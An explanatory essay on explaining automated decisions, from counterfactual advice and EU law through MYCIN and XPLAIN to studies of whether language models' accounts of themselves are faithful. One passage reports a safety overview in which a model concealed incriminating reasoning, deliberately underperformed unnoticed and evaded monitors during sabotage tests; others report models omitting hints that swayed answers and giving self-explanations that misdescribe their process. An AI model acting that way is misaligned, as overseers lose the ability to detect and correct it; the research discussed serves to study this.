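Karimi and colleagues complain that counterfactual explanations tell people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". People in Zhou and colleagues' treasure hunt gave low ratings to messages of that sort. But the program doesn't contain all the information Elena needs to work out how to get there. Her saving habits weren't an input, so a complete and faithful account of how the program reached its decision wouldn't mention them, yet she needs to consider them to choose well between a pay rise and a bigger balance.

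### When the advice fails

Suppose Elena gets her rise to $85,000, saves 30% of it, and applies again a year later with a total of exactly $225,000, but the lender has since raised the threshold to $235,000, and the program rejects her again. The lender's explanation of the first refusal is still true. Karimi and colleagues object that earlier work inferred what a person should do in the future from what would have had to be different in the past, and a changed rule is one reason to be cautious about that inference. Their own method assumes that the rule stays fixed. The lender could promise to honour its advice for a year, but Elena would then be relying on the promise, which is not part of any explanation of the first decision.

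Other advice fails because nobody can follow it. An applicant can't become younger or change her race, and Karimi and colleagues credit Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) with building such limits into the search. They add that some things can change even though nobody can change them directly. Elena can't set her own credit score, but it may rise if she earns or saves more. A method that recommends a higher score doesn't show her how to raise it, and one that treats the score as fixed will miss ways of getting the loan.

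Some advice works for the applicant but defeats the purpose of the rule. Elena could borrow $5,000 from her family, a way of raising a balance that Karimi and colleagues mention. Her total would reach $225,000 and the program would approve the loan. But if the lender looks at balances because people with savings tend to repay, the borrowed money is no evidence that Elena will repay, and she would owe $5,000 more than before. She would get the approval she wants without the savings that her balance is meant to indicate.

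The explanation was excellent for her task, but giving it was a mistake for the lender's. Wachter and colleagues list fear of such gaming among the reasons companies keep their methods secret. If enough applicants borrow from relatives, the lender may also stop relying on balances, and the advice will then fail the next person who follows it honestly.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what a company owes someone in Elena's position. A mobile phone company had refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

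The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in CK's situation to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court handling her case, this information made her look like a very good credit risk, although the actual assessment had found the opposite.

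An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should hand over the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought it should also list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation she had received.

The Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, held instead that a company doesn't meet its duty merely by giving the person a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the decision, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even if the process is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal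 a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The judges said the Vienna court *could* find it sufficiently clear to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. They did not require such a counterfactual explanation, and they left the Vienna court to decide whether one would be enough for her.

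The judges objected to a list of every step because of its length and difficulty, not because it is a complete set of instructions for producing the decision, so their ruling doesn't defeat the instruction claim. Elena's rule is one line of arithmetic, which she could easily understand. It would help her more than any single counterfactual, because she could use it to check every combination of salary and balance she might manage.

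The judges also had a different task in mind from Elena's. They held that the main purpose of this information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. That purpose changes which counterfactuals are useful. The expert's examples of the data about CK included her date of birth, address and sex. Suppose, for illustration, that the company would have accepted a man with otherwise identical data. This fact might be the most useful thing anyone could tell CK if she wanted to complain, but it is useless to her as advice, and a method that leaves out whatever she can't change would omit it.

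The task therefore affects what the company should say, as the ranking version of the task view implies. But the company can't give a false account to help CK complain, because it still has to explain what it actually did. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues held that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice has since found "a genuine right to an explanation" in it, but that right doesn't include advice on how to get a phone contract next time.

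### Article 86

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, described in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page. The right applies when an organisation has based a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention what they could change.

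This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It may therefore matter most when an employee makes the final decision after looking at a system's output, because the GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

It should be clearer whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending regulation took effect which, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, postpones three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the regulation doesn't postpone. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, also notes that the regulation leaves other dates unchanged.

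On this reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A company could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk systems to explain, and a court might have to decide whether that is correct.

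## Rule-based programs that explained themselves by quoting their rules

A company that must explain the procedure it "actually applied" could do so more easily if its program consisted of rules that people could read. Researchers at Stanford University built such a program, MYCIN, in the 1970s. It advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a patient's infection and which drugs to prescribe. MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge collected from human experts. It stored that knowledge as if-then rules and could display them to anyone who asked.

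### WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. It looked for rules that could reach the goal and checked their conditions. If it couldn't yet tell whether a condition held, finding out became a new goal, and it looked for rules that could reach that one. When no rule could help, it asked the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, trace part of a consultation in which the program was trying to identify bacteria from a patient's blood:

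1. Rule 003 could help identify the bacteria, but only once the program had their general category.
2. Rule 037 could suggest the category. It covers bacteria that are gram-negative (they don't hold the violet dye in a standard laboratory test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, if the patient didn't catch them in hospital.
3. The program had already established everything except where the patient caught the infection.
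4. No rule could settle that, so it asked the doctor.

If the doctor typed WHY instead of answering, the program displayed Rule 037. It listed the three conditions it had established and the one still open, and added that an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence (0.8, where 1 means certainty) for the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Typing WHY again moved up the chain of rules to Rule 003, and typing HOW moved down it. When the doctor asked how the program had established that the bacteria could live with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027. When he asked the same about the dye test, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question he had answered.

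These explanations were faithful because the program put them together from its record of every goal, the rules it had tried and whether each had succeeded. It also followed its rules in Fodor's sense, because a stored copy of each rule helped cause what it did.

### A rule about children's teeth

Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, built GUIDON to tutor medical students using the same rules that MYCIN quoted to explain its advice. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reports his surprise at how little these explanations could help a student. He supports this with a detailed analysis of the rules, not a comparison of students' test scores.

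One problem was that WHY only meant "Why do you want this information?" A student reading Rule 037 might wonder why it matters where the patient caught the infection, but she had no command for asking that, and the program had no answer stored.

Another rule, about the antibiotic tetracycline, was much simpler: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this rule was so hard to understand (he remembers the age limit as seven). He knew what all the words meant, but not why the rule was correct.

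The missing reason is that the drug builds up in a child's growing bones, which blackens the permanent teeth, and people don't want black teeth. MYCIN could follow the rule without this reason because it is the same for every child.

Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that may kill her, and tetracycline is the only drug likely to work. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent blackened teeth can see that death would be worse, and Clancey points out that the doctor can then break the rule deliberately. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether to break it here. A rule against giving penicillin to patients with a severe allergy to it would look much the same, but breaking that one could kill the patient.

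Someone writing instructions could add an exception for life-threatening infections, but would find Clancey's other example harder to anticipate. People normally caught *Coccidioides* meningitis in California's San Joaquin Valley, but it once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because freak winds had carried the organism there. Clancey says this "violates all the rules", though a doctor who understands how the organism reaches people can make sense of it.

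Experts don't necessarily think through such reasons, though. When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they followed, many couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. So the story about teeth may describe neither how MYCIN reached its advice nor how an expert would have.

A false explanation can help someone learn a rule. Medical students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid. It would be a poor guide to exceptions, because there is no reason to expect the rule to fail where the explanation implies it should.

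### Support, structure and strategy

Clancey divided what the rules left out into three kinds of knowledge. He illustrated them with Rule 543, which lists *E. coli* and two other bacteria as possible causes when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids and the only evidence is circumstantial.

| Kind of knowledge | What it provides | Example for Rule 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Why the rule is correct | Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |
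| Structural | How to classify the facts and diagnoses in the rule | Taking steroids is one of several things that lower a patient's defences, and these bacteria are unusual causes of meningitis |
| Strategic | When to consider the rule | Look for anything that widens the range of possible causes |

Some of the structural gaps were very basic. Nothing in MYCIN recorded that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

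A faithful explanation of the order of MYCIN's questions does not teach a student how to diagnose meningitis. The program considered whether a patient was an alcoholic before it considered steroids because it tried its rules in numerical order, and the rule about alcoholism, number 535, came first. The numbers reflected the order in which people had entered the rules, not a medical reason that a student could learn from.

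Elsewhere the order had a purpose that the rules didn't record. The alcoholism rule first checks that the patient is over 17, which keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks. Clancey later rebuilt the system as NEOMYCIN, which stored general strategies, such as considering common causes before unusual ones, separately from the medical facts. The people who wrote the original rules had to spend many hours with the developers working out what the parts of those rules were for.

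Even when a program contains the reasons for its rules, someone must decide how many to show. A full account of the tetracycline rule would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought an explanation could stop when it reached something the listener already accepted, such as the fact that people don't want black teeth.

Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes a prototype that let users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. One user with a rating of 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. The program gave one intermediate step, too much calcium in the blood. When the user asked for more detail, it added that the calcium comes from the breakdown of bone and passes into the urine.

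### XPLAIN's record of how it wrote a program

Clancey had to recover reasons that MYCIN's developers had left out. Swartout (1983) describes XPLAIN, a system that kept the reasons from the start by writing the advice program itself and recording how it did so. It used a *domain model*, which contained facts about the subject, and *domain principles*, which prescribed what to do. An automatic programmer began with an abstract goal and used both to break it into more and more specific steps until it had a working program. To justify a step, XPLAIN looked up how it had arrived at that step.

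In the case of tetracycline, a principle might be "Don't give a drug to patients in whom it causes an undesirable change", and a fact might be that tetracycline blackens the teeth of children under eight. The automatic programmer could combine the two to derive the rule against giving tetracycline to these children, and its record of the derivation would link the rule to the blackening of their teeth.

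Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major parts of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug, and judged the new explanations better. According to Wallis and Shortliffe, the system also kept track of which kinds of user were likely to be interested in each piece of code.

MYCIN's record showed how it had applied its rules to a patient, while XPLAIN's showed how the program had come to contain its steps. XPLAIN's justifications accurately described that process, but they could be only as good as the principles someone had supplied. The principle about undesirable changes provides no way to weigh black teeth against death, so a doctor with a dying six-year-old would still have to make that judgment herself.

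### Clancey's second thoughts

In his 1993 notes, Clancey says he once thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called it a *design rationale*, an account of why people designed the program as they did. He thought any number of rationales were possible for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances in which people used it, which could change. A useful rationale would mention what had been wrong with the previous version, given how people had been using it.

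This makes the reasons Clancey collected for MYCIN's rules look like *post-hoc rationales*, reasons given afterwards that may justify a behaviour without having produced it. He doesn't use that term, but it fits the tetracycline rule, since the program never used any information about teeth. It fits XPLAIN less well, because XPLAIN's facts and principles did produce the code.

His point has a limit, because whether tetracycline blackens children's teeth doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. But the blackening might stop being a good enough reason for the rule if, for example, dentists found a cheap way to remove the stains.

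Clancey also came to think that students should do more of the explaining. He writes that if he had held this view in 1975, he would have given them MYCIN before building GUIDON and challenged them to find cases in the clinic where it failed. They would have had to explain why it failed, and so would have learned both the rules and their limits.

### A robot that asks for a reason

MYCIN gave people its rules but not the reasons behind them. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, a program that controlled a simulated robot, took typed instructions in English, and tried to work out the reasons for them itself.

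They explain the problem with an example. Someone wants an office door held open and tells a robot to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. A robot that memorised the instruction would fetch a red block every time it had to hold a door open. Any object would do, whatever its colour or shape, as long as it is heavy enough, say more than five pounds, and the robot can pick it up.

Instructo-Soar simulated the instructed step and the steps after it, using its stored knowledge of each action's effects, to find out which features mattered. If the simulation reached the goal, it served as an explanation of why the instruction worked. The program then formed a general rule that included only the features used in that explanation.

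In the main demonstration, a person taught the system to pick up a red block, starting with "Move to the yellow table." On the first run it couldn't explain this step, because it had no information about what "pick up" was supposed to achieve or which steps would follow. Instead it memorised the sequence, which worked only for the original task from the original starting position. Afterwards it guessed the goal from what had changed, let the instructor correct the guess, and went back over the steps in simulation. It learned from the first step to move to whichever table the object is on, if the object is small and the gripper is open. It could then pick up a green block too.

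Huffman and Laird also removed some of the program's stored knowledge, including the fact that closing the hand around a block means holding it. The simulation no longer reached the goal, so the program had to guess which conditions mattered. Without corrections from the instructor, its new rule was too narrow because it covered only blocks, and too broad because it included blocks too large for the gripper.

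Sometimes the instructor could supply the reason. When the instructor typed "Never grasp green blocks", the program asked why. If the instructor answered "Trust me", the program learned only to avoid grasping green blocks. If the answer was "Green blocks are explosive", the program could combine this with a stored fact that touching an explosive object may set it off. It then learned to avoid grasping anything explosive, so it would also avoid blue blocks if someone later told it they were explosive.

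The instructor could have typed "Never grasp anything explosive" in the first place, but the robot would still have needed the fact about green blocks to apply that instruction. Someone giving instructions often doesn't know which facts the listener lacks, and the question "Why?" is a way of finding out.

This is an unusually clear demonstration of what a reason can add to an instruction, though the setting was very simple. The program had complete and accurate information about its room, and Huffman and Laird say that it couldn't yet deal with incorrect knowledge. If it had stored something false about an action, it might have found a wrong explanation and learned a bad rule from it. The rules it learned also left out the reasoning behind them, so the program could act without repeating it, as an experienced doctor can.

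### Coffee and pancakes

More recent programs can explain their actions in terms of goals and preferences. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) works with *belief-desire-intention agents*, programs that keep track of conditions ("beliefs") and goals ("desires") and pursue the goals by choosing among stored plans. In the paper's example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, the machine in its colleague Ann's office, or a shop. To use the kitchen, it needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's.

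Suppose the agent fetches its own card and someone asks why. The full explanation has six parts: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, its own card was available, it could get a staff card, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the person asks a *contrastive* question, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the agent needs to give only two of these parts, that its own card was available and that it preferred to use that one.

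In the basic method, if an option was available and the agent didn't take it, the explanation lists that option as less preferred. This would be wrong for an agent that just takes the first available option, much as MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order. Winikoff's method avoids this mistake if the designer has marked the choice as one that the agent makes in a fixed order.

The contrastive explanations were much shorter than the full ones on 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans. Their median length hardly changed as the full ones grew beyond ten parts. Winikoff then showed people six decisions, three by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. He analysed 104 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers.

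People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They reported understanding the system better in only one of the six scenarios, which could easily be due to chance. When Winikoff showed people both versions, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one of those last two, the contrastive version explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, and so didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suggests that people may not have been wondering about tossing it.

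However, neither version produced significantly more trust than giving no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations may lower people's confidence.

Lower confidence can be a good result if an explanation reveals a mistake, but Winikoff describes the systems in his study as trustworthy. He also measured only how well participants thought they understood the systems. Participants did not have to predict what the robot would do with the next pancake or decide when to overrule it, as a doctor might have to overrule the rule about tetracycline.

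## Whether a language model's account of itself must be true or only useful

MYCIN could show the rule it had used because it recorded every rule it tried. People keep no such record of their decisions, yet they can nearly always give reasons for them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that these reasons don't come from introspection. Researchers now raise the same doubt about language models, which will also explain almost anything they have done when asked.

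### Four identical pairs of stockings

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. People chose the right-most pair nearly four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

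In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "Name a detergent." Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". On average, eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, from 10% to 20%. When the experimenters asked students why they had given an answer, the students hardly ever mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

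Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked why they responded as they did, they answer with a theory about what usually causes that kind of response. The answer is correct if the theory happens to fit, but the person has not observed the cause. Their best evidence comes from a study in which 152 students read a distressing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the effect. Readers who saw it only afterwards predicted almost exactly the same thing, so an outsider could have guessed what the first group reported.

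The researchers admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. Even so, the studies can't show how often people are wrong about themselves in ordinary life.

### What people do know about their choices

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested the wrong thing. Position was a cause of the decision, and someone can know how she made a decision without knowing what caused it. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the knit of each pair and not know why the last pair looked finer. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't much help someone who asked why she chose that pair, since he wanted to know the causes.

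Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found people to be much better informed. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size and nearby traffic, then said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they estimated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

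To check whether the participants had just inferred their weights from their own choices, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The participants still did better, by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Nisbett and Wilson's theory can't easily explain this, because the observers saw the same choices and had much the same general knowledge.

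The conditions made accurate reporting easier, though. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. About half of those choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were also less accurate in describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% got this entirely right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The researchers also didn't ask about any influence like the position of the stockings. People may report the features they deliberately compare quite accurately and still miss influences they would never suspect.

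### Three standards

There are at least three ways to judge what the shoppers said, and they apply equally to a language model.

The *truth standard* requires a self-explanation to match the process that produced the behaviour. This is the standard for a faithful explanation, which is what most people expect when they ask "Why did you do that?" They would feel misled if they learned the answer was invented, even if believing it had done them no harm.

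The *usefulness standard* requires a model's explanation of itself to help people predict or correct the behaviour it explains. A large language model performs too many calculations for anyone to take in, so any account people can follow must leave out nearly all of them. It is sensible to keep the details that help people predict or correct the behaviour.

The *justification standard* requires a self-explanation to give a good reason for the behaviour. That reason need not have played any part in producing the behaviour, so a post-hoc rationale can meet the standard. A mathematician who publishes a proof doesn't have to describe the false starts, because readers want to know whether the theorem is true. A doctor who reads a model's diagnosis may likewise care most about whether the symptoms support it.

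"My mother uses Tide" may be a decent reason to buy Tide, but it isn't why the word came to a student's mind. "I tend to prefer whichever pair I look at last" may well have been true and would have been useful to a stocking seller, but it is no reason to think the last pair was better.

### A sum done by two routes

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for *features*, patterns of activity inside the model that respond to particular things, and followed how some affect others. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95.

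The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to add in a different way. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people similarly answer with the accepted theory.

The model's account is a good justification, since anyone can use it to check that the answer is 95. It is also useful for predicting the model's answers as long as the model adds correctly, because different procedures can have the same output. But it isn't true, and this would matter to someone diagnosing a faulty model. Suppose a fault made the last-digit route treat 6 and 9 as 0 and 1. Someone carrying in the usual way would have nothing to carry and would get 81. The model's other route would still give about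 92, so we would expect the model to answer 91.

The researchers tested the last-digit route by interfering with it. In one text, the model had to work out the year of a journal volume, and it used the same feature for 6 and 9 to arrive at 1995. When they replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

This is strong evidence about a few prompts given to one small model, and the researchers acknowledge that their method captures only part of what happens inside it. They also found that the model's written reasoning was faithful when it had to find the square root of 0.64, which it did by using the square root of 64. But when it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, it couldn't calculate the cosine. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4, so the model worked backwards from that and gave the cosine as 0.8.

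### Hints that models leave out

Tracing takes a lot of work, so researchers often use a simpler test. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, a faithful account should mention the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites work by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues as showing that a model's written reasoning can omit information that affected its answer, such as a hint.

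*Reasoning models* write a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through a problem, before they write the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares how often the two texts acknowledge a misleading hint. It covers 12 models that anyone can download and 10,506 cases in which such a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. It acknowledged the hint in both texts in about 32% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

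Someone who read only the answers would therefore learn about the hint in roughly a third of cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the chain of thought. The gap was wider for some models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Models were also less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule.

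These figures measure whether a model's explanation mentions a hint, which is not quite the same as whether it describes the hint's role accurately. An explanation can mention a hint without saying that the model relied on it. It can also omit the hint and still give correct reasons for a correct answer, which may be all the user wants. But the hints here were misleading, so a user who sees only reasons for the wrong answer lacks the best clue that something went wrong.

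A model may also have no single step to report. *Thought Branches* raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. The paper investigates this by *resampling*, restarting the model's reasoning from different points to see how the final answers change. If the bias in each sentence is small enough, every sentence could look reasonable even though the chain of thought as a whole leans towards the hinted answer.

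More capable models may also become better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's *monitorability*, or how well others can detect what it is doing, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. In some tests it deliberately performed badly without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out sabotage.

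Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so it shows what the model can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

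### Reports that matched the process

A model that leaves something out of its account of itself may still be able to report it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences and then asked about them directly. They used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained the models on 50 of each character's choices but never showed them the weights.

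In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the training, the models' reports correlated with those same weights at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports about half the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped when the models chose for new characters using preferences the researchers had not instilled. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. These figures are not far below what Morris and colleagues found in people.

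Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught a model to describe Macbeth's tastes, without the description depending on the process that makes the choices. Such a description still meets the truth standard if it is accurate. But we have less reason to trust it when nobody has checked it, because it could stay the same when the process changes.

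Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about what happens inside them. Some questions were about what kind of text activates a given feature. Others were about how the output would change if someone replaced part of the model's internal activity or deleted a phrase such as "Hint: B" from the prompt. The researchers could find the right answers to questions about output changes by making the change and observing the result, which is an intervention in the terms of a causal model.

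For the questions about features, several models described Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model made by Meta. After training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, while Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another family, scored 70. A much larger Llama model scored 64. With a method that used no training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, described the features just as well as Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model's score rose to 74 when the researchers gave it a better translation between its internal activity and the smaller model's. Much of the advantage may therefore come from a similar internal format, which related models can share. The researchers also acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the model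 that explains but not the one it describes.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test. The experimenters add the pattern of activity for some concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices an injected thought. On control trials they add nothing. Models could sometimes detect the injection and name the concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified "all caps" but also described the thought as overly intense. The paper warns that such details may be embellishments, encouraged by the wording of the question. So a single answer can contain both an accurate report and an invented description, and a user would have no obvious way to tell them apart.

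The control trials are essential because a model that always claimed to notice something would otherwise appear to detect every inserted concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, uses instructions that tell the model half the trials will be controls, and has graders check separately whether the model detected a thought and whether it named the right one. But all these tests concern a state that the experimenters created, and noticing an inserted concept is very different from knowing why one recommended a particular drug.

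### Predicting the next answer

If we can't easily look inside a model, we can ask whether its explanations help anyone predict it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two details. It predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers scored the improvement as

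NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that comes from the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, with NSG scores from 11% to 36.5%. The average gain was smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, and largest for diagnosing diabetes, at 43%.

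*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tests whether explanations help people and other models predict a model's behavior. It treats this as a measure of usefulness, whereas Mayne and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithfulness. They reason that an explanation that reveals how a model decides should help an observer predict what the model does next. That is plausible, but an explanation could also help an observer without revealing how the model decides.

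Mayne and colleagues tested whether self-explanations help only because they are plausible. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. If only plausibility mattered, the replacements should have done as well, but they did slightly worse in every case. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. For Claude 4.5, the scores were 30.2% and 28.0%.

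The paper emphasises the advantage, which does suggest that models know something about themselves that others don't. But the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, and they came from models with no access to the process they were explaining. So most of what made the explanations useful was available to an outsider, as it was for the readers of *Rabbit, Run*.

About 6% to 15% of self-explanations were bad enough that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Its explanation was a respectable moral justification but useless for predicting what the model would do.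 The explanation was probably also false, though each model answered each question only once, so some inconsistency could be due to chance.

The wider results give little support to the idea that the model in this case was concealing a bias, though it looks that way. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the next case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. They add that the results don't show how faithful a model would be if it had a reason to hide something.

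### When a useful account stops working

If a model's explanation of itself predicts its behavior well, does it matter whether the explanation is true? Suppose a housing office uses a language model to sort repair requests. The manager, Farah, asks why it marked one urgent, and it answers, "Because the tenant reported a leak." In fact, the model marks a request urgent whenever a photograph is attached. The office's form asks tenants to send a photograph of any leak, and few tenants send one otherwise.

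| | Requests | With a photograph | Marked urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks, old form | 200 | 190 | 190 |
| Other repairs, old form | 800 | 10 | 10 |
| Leaks, new form | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Other repairs, new form | 800 | 800 | 800 |

With the old form, the explanation lets Farah correctly predict the model's decision in 980 of 1,000 cases. If she would have been right 90% of the time without it, the explanation's NSG is 0.08/0.10, or 80%. That is more than twice the best overall score among the models Mayne and colleagues tested. A leak is also a strong reason to treat a repair as urgent. So the explanation easily meets the usefulness and justification standards, although it is false.

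Then the office changes the form to require a photograph with every request. The model marks all 1,000 requests urgent, and the explanation now predicts its decision correctly for only 200 of them. The explanation also misleads Farah about how to fix the model. She needs to stop it from seeing the photographs, but she might instead write it a stricter definition of a leak, which would have no effect.

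A defender of the usefulness standard can say that we judged the explanation on too few tasks. If the tasks had included the new form and the repair, "Because there was a photograph" would have scored higher, and the true explanation would also have been the more useful one. This is a good reply, and Farah could put it into practice with Li and colleagues' method by submitting the same request twice, once with the photograph and once without, to see whether the decision changes.

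But she would have to suspect the photographs first. If she knew which conditions would change and which part of the process was at fault, she could test the explanation on those points, but she asked the model partly because she didn't know. She can't accept a good record on the old forms in place of a true explanation, since both explanations did well there and she could have learned what to test from only one of them.

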